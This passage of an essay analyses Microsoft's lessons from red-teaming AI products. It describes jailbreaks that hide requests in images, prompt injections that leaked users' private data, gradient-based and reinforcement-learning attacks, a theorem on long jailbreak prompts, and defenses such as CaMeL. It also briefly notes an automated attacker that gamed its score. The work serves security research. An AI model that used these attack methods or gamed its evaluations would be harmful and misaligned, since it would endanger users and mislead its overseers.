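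Linux maintainers still have to decide what goes into it. OpenAI reports that they are patching quickly, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, maintainers describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed". Both may be true. In May, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had already asked people who submit AI-generated reports to verify them and help with the repair. OpenAI's agents can do some of that work, but a maintainer who accepts a patch is still responsible if it breaks something else.

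### Judging harm

A program can check many Linux kernel flaws by testing whether the attack gives the user full control of the machine. There is no similarly clear test for a chatbot's reply to someone whose mother has just died, so the success of automated checking on Linux is little evidence that it could do the work in Microsoft's third case study.

Automated judges can fail even when the goal seems clear. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking program had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defense. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the contest, software scored the entries by what the AI agent did. They found cases where this scoring failed and brought in human judges for appeals.

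So there is good reason to keep people checking the scores, but what they add depends on the kind of harm. A chemist can correctly judge whether a set of instructions would work when a language model gets it wrong. But when people disagree about what counts as harmful, as Feffer and colleagues found they often do with hate speech, there may be no correct answer for a human judge to find. The main reason to involve people is then that the product will affect them, or people like them, rather than that they are more accurate.

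Microsoft has since looked outside the company for more of this knowledge. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft has funded 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on the research, and is recruiting specialists in particular languages, cultures and technical fields to join its tests. Siva Kumar goes further than Lesson 5, calling outside expertise "essential" in many cases.

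The EXTRA announcement doesn't mention the 2025 paper, but in it Siva Kumar, who co-wrote the paper, thanks six of his co-authors. EXTRA is therefore evidence that the team still believes in the lesson, not independent support for it. The gifts may be modest. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000. If the other 17 gifts were the same size, the total would be $450,000, well under half the cost of OpenAI's Linux run.

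### Deciding what to test

The claim that people must decide what to test has held up best, but partly because nobody in these studies tried letting a program decide. Programs only searched for ways to reach goals that people had chosen. Dreadnode chose the secrets that Crucible users had to extract, Nasr and colleagues took their attack goals from existing benchmarks, and OpenAI's agents looked for a kind of flaw that security engineers have worried about for decades.

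A language model could suggest goals, and some might be better than a tired tester's. People don't always choose well either; Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found a drift towards easily measured risks. But someone has to decide whether a few weeks of testing should go to automated scams, stereotypes in pictures or a chatbot's replies to the bereaved. That decision depends on whose harm the company is most willing to risk missing, and a higher attack success rate can't settle it.

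## Simple attacks and the claim that security work never ends

Attackers also have limited time, and most will choose the easiest method that works. Lesson 2, that an attacker can break an AI system without computing gradients, and Lesson 8, that the work of securing an AI system is never finished, both build on this. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't think defenders can make attacks impossible, so they want defenders to make an attack cost more than the attacker can gain.

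For an attacker who is after money, an attack is worth trying if

p × V > C + q × L,

where p is the chance of success, V is the gain, C is the cost of trying, q is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss if that happens. Suppose a scammer can send an email with hidden instructions for one cent, at no risk. If it works on one assistant in 1,000 and each success brings in $100, the average return is ten cents per email. A defense that cuts the success rate to one in 10,000 also cuts the return to one cent. The scammer now only breaks even, although the assistant is still vulnerable.

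This reasoning doesn't cover everyone the red team worries about. A bored teenager may not care about the return, and an ordinary user who gets harmful advice isn't attacking anything. An attack that is barely worth the attacker's effort may also do a lot of damage, because the victim can lose much more than the attacker gains.

### What a gradient-based attack needs

A gradient measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. With an image classifier, the attacker calculates this for every pixel, adjusts each one slightly to make the desired label more likely, and repeats. The changes are so small that a person may not notice them.

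Text is harder because an attacker can't change a word by 1%. The attacker can use gradients to guess which replacements might help, but still has to try them. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a well-known attack of this kind on language models, takes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce about a line of text, or 20 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

The attacker also needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which most companies that sell access to a model keep secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model, use its gradients to build an attack, and try that attack on a closed model, but it may not work there.

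### The evidence for simple attacks

Lesson 2 borrows its slogan from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The paper examined phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, a commercial detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these and stopped when they had found 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector. The alterations were mostly crude, such as a blurry logo (23 pages) or a cropped one (20 pages).

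Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain nobody used gradients, since a page doesn't show how its maker produced it. Their sample also favours their conclusion, because if an attack had worked so well that the detector rated a page harmless with high confidence, the page would never have reached the analysts. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly reports no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. But it takes this from other work by Apruzzese, so it is not independent confirmation.

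Microsoft's evidence includes the first case study, in which the team tested a model that reads both images and text. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers asked in text, but they could often get it to comply, without using gradients, by putting the request in the image.

Other operations combined several weaknesses. In one, the testers used handwritten prompt injections to learn about a system's internal functions and eventually obtained users' private data. Testers who only optimised the model's input could have missed this route, because the route depended on what the rest of the system would do with the model's output.

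These examples show that simple methods can be enough, but not that they work as well as gradient-based ones, because Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report trying both on the same system.

### Gradient-free does not mean simple

An attack that doesn't use gradients can still take a lot of skill. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team used 9,982, which makes the winning attack seem about 30 times more efficient.

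But the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who relied on extensive knowledge of how web pages work and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. They had deliberately waited to see how others did, so their attack took less than 42 days of work. The fourth-placed team apparently automated most of the work. Which attack is more practical depends on whether an attacker is more limited by queries or by experts.

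Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 defenses for language models, come closest to making the comparison missing from the Microsoft paper. They call current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Yet their gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, a defense that adds protective text to the prompt. Reinforcement learning, in which the attacking program learns from its successes and failures, did only slightly better, at 98%. These results cover one defense, so they are limited evidence of how well gradient-based attacks work in general.

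The reinforcement learning attack also computes gradients, but it uses them to improve the attacker's own language model, so it doesn't need the target's weights. Few security managers would call it a simple attack, because it requires computing power and people who know how to train a model.

Developers had tested these defenses with fixed lists of known, much simpler attacks, most of which had hardly worked. Even allowing for the extra tries that adaptive attackers get, this weakens the broader claim that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. The claim probably holds for poorly protected systems, which may include many of the products Microsoft tested, but attackers have to work harder against a system with a decent defense.

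Bullwinkel and colleagues partly accept this. They say simple attacks are popular because most models currently take little effort to jailbreak, which implies that attackers would change their methods if jailbreaking became harder.

Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. By the cost argument, the same defense might be good enough for a shopping assistant, because few people would spend that much to make it misbehave, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that can move a company's money.

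A red team therefore has good reason to start with the most likely attacker, as Lesson 2 advises, but it must also consider less likely ones if the possible damage is large. The two kinds of attacker may also become harder to tell apart. If other agents can find flaws as cheaply as OpenAI's did in the Linux kernel, work that once took a skilled specialist may soon be cheap.

### A theorem about long prompts

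Lesson 8 depends on the claim that training alone can't make a model safe. In support, Bullwinkel and colleagues state that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will make it do so. They cite *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), which proves a narrower result.

The proof treats a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. A prompt changes these weights. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad component are

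α ÷ (1 − α) × P₋(s) ÷ P₊(s),

where P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities that the bad and good components would have written s themselves. A prompt that sounds much more like the bad component therefore moves the model towards it.

Wolf and colleagues then make two assumptions. One is that the components stay different enough for each sentence typical of the bad one to raise the logarithm of the odds by more than some amount β on average. The other concerns behaviour, which they score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the bad component's average score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It follows that a prompt of

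(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences can bring the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, where ε is as small as one likes.

Their experiments with Llama models suggest values of 5 to 20 for β and 18 to 30 for log(1/α). These are rough estimates, because nobody can take the bad component out of a real model, and the researchers used a model trained to behave badly in its place. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives:

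| Weight of the bad component | log(1/α) | Sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 66 million | 18 | 5 |
| About 1 in 11 trillion | 30 | 7 |

So making the bad behaviour about 160,000 times rarer costs the attacker two more sentences.

The Microsoft paper overstates this result. The theorem is about kinds of behaviour, such as being rude or agreeable, not particular outputs. It covers only the next sentence the model writes, and it assumes the model has a bad component that stays bad and distinct. An output can be possible even if the model has no such component. Language models typically give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so the paper's version would apply to practically anything someone could write. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite experiments, but these can only show that the claim holds for the outputs someone tried.

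Even the narrower theorem is a problem for a strategy of making attacks harder, because the attacker's prompt grows only with the logarithm of the improvement in safety. Similarly, generating n answers and showing the user the best one adds only log(n)/β sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times smaller in a model without training on human ratings. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and therefore easier to bring out with the right prompt.

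The proof does not cover the product around the model, however. A company can limit the length of prompts, filter the answers, block suspicious users or deny the model permission to send email. If training becomes more expensive for the defender but barely raises the attacker's costs, the money is better spent on these measures.

### Raising the price

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook did this against spam. An attacker had to get past checks for automated activity, for fake or stolen accounts and for unusual behaviour before a model judged the content. A blocked spammer usually couldn't tell which check had failed, so had to try many changes to get through.

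Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend break-fix cycles for generative AI. Microsoft used them on its Phi-3 language models. The red team attacks the model, the developers try to repair the weaknesses it finds, and the cycle repeats until the model resists a wide range of attacks. Since a repair can create a new weakness, the authors suggest that "purple teaming", in which attack and defense continue side by side, may work better than a single round. In SC Media, Siva Kumar called the work a "continuous game of cat and mouse".

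How much harder this makes attacks depends on how inventive the red team is. Nasr and colleagues broke several models whose developers had trained them on a set of known attacks. One of these defenses, Circuit Breakers, failed against every attack goal in the test. In earlier research on image models, training gave real protection only when it included new attacks aimed at the model as it changed, and even then only against attacks of that type. A break-fix cycle resembles this successful method, though it is much slower, if testers adapt to each repair, but rerunning the same prompts is more like the training on known attacks that failed.

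Governments can also make attacks less worthwhile by requiring companies to follow better security practices, which increases C in the formula above, and by punishing attackers, which increases L. Punishment does little to deter attackers who live somewhere the police can't reach, because q is then close to zero.

### Is safety a technical problem?

Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast their view with that of Safe Superintelligence, a company OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and two others started in 2024. The company describes safety as a technical problem to solve through engineering and scientific breakthroughs, and plans to keep safety ahead of its systems' abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues welcome breakthroughs but think it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety.

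Safe Superintelligence has a better case than this suggests. Laws and economics can still matter to a technical problem. Technical work has also produced protection that attackers can't break on any realistic budget. Nasr and colleagues point out that many security mechanisms hold because breaking them would take more computing power than current technology can supply. Attackers have to go around the encryption instead, for example by stealing a password or tricking an employee.

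The company is also trying to solve a different problem. A break-fix cycle depends on people being able to fix the system after it breaks. That is a reasonable assumption for an email assistant, but people might not be able to fix an AI system far more capable than they are. Anyone who expects to build such a system has good reason to want a solution beforehand.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that even if engineers could guarantee that an AI system would follow a set of rules, people would later want different rules. This is a good argument that the work won't end, but a system that reliably followed whatever rules it was given would be much better than anything Microsoft tested. Updating its rules would be much easier than today's red teaming.

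### The buffer overflow forecast

Some of the press took Lesson 8 as an admission of defeat, with headlines such as Inside Telecom's *Microsoft Admits AI Can’t Be Secured After Testing Redmond' Products*. InfoWorld introduced its article *Secure AI?* with the words "Dream on" but reported the claim more accurately, saying that the work will never be complete. By contrast, CRN called the threats "solvable" in its headline, a word that Siva Kumar doesn't use in the article.

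The lesson ends with an optimistic forecast. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to become a smaller problem over time, as buffer overflows have. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there. The extra data spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can sometimes use it to take over the program. Buffer overflows were a major problem in the early 2000s. They still occur, but safer programming languages and several layers of protection have made them much harder to exploit.

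In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about a similar comparison, between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. The NCSC therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

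The same objection applies to buffer overflows. A computer can check whether data fits into a piece of memory, but it has no equally definite way to check whether a model is treating a sentence as an instruction. Still, the NCSC and Microsoft disagree less than the headlines suggest. Microsoft's forecast relies on layered protection and secure design, and it doesn't say that prompt injection will disappear. The NCSC wants developers to treat models as "confusable deputies" and to limit what a tricked model can do, according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*.

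CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is a good example of this approach. It uses two language models. One receives the user's request and writes a short program of steps to carry it out, without reading any untrusted material. The other reads the emails or web pages but can't use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every tool use, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes.

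If a user asks such an assistant to summarise an email, hidden text in the email can't add a step that forwards the user's mail to a stranger. The hidden text may still make the summary misleading, because the second model has to read it. The design also fits some jobs badly, such as "do whatever my boss asks in this email", where the steps have to depend on the untrusted text.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Spotlighting had looked good. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) puts it well ahead of Spotlighting on security, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks. Five of the researchers who later broke the 12 defenses had helped design CaMeL, but they didn't include it among the 12, so its benchmark score deserves some caution. It does have an advantage over those defenses, because it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. An adaptive attacker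 who fools the second model still has to get past the security rules.

The forecast has not yet come true. In 2026, Microsoft's red team still found that hidden instructions were its most reliable way to compromise agents. But the paper gives no date for its "eventually". Designs like CaMeL also make the forecast more believable than it was in January 2025, at least for assistants whose steps a program can set in advance.

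For ordinary software, developers can sometimes do more than make attacks harder. They can write a mathematical proof that a program will never fail in a particular way, such as with a memory error, and have a computer check every step. This has traditionally been slow. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years.

Such a proof rules out only the failure someone has specified. A proof about memory errors would not have prevented the flaw in Microsoft's video service, which let an attacker misuse the server's requests. Engineers could write a rule against that misuse, and perhaps prove that software like CaMeL's always enforces its rules, but they don't know how to write an exact rule for what a chatbot should never say to someone who is grieving.
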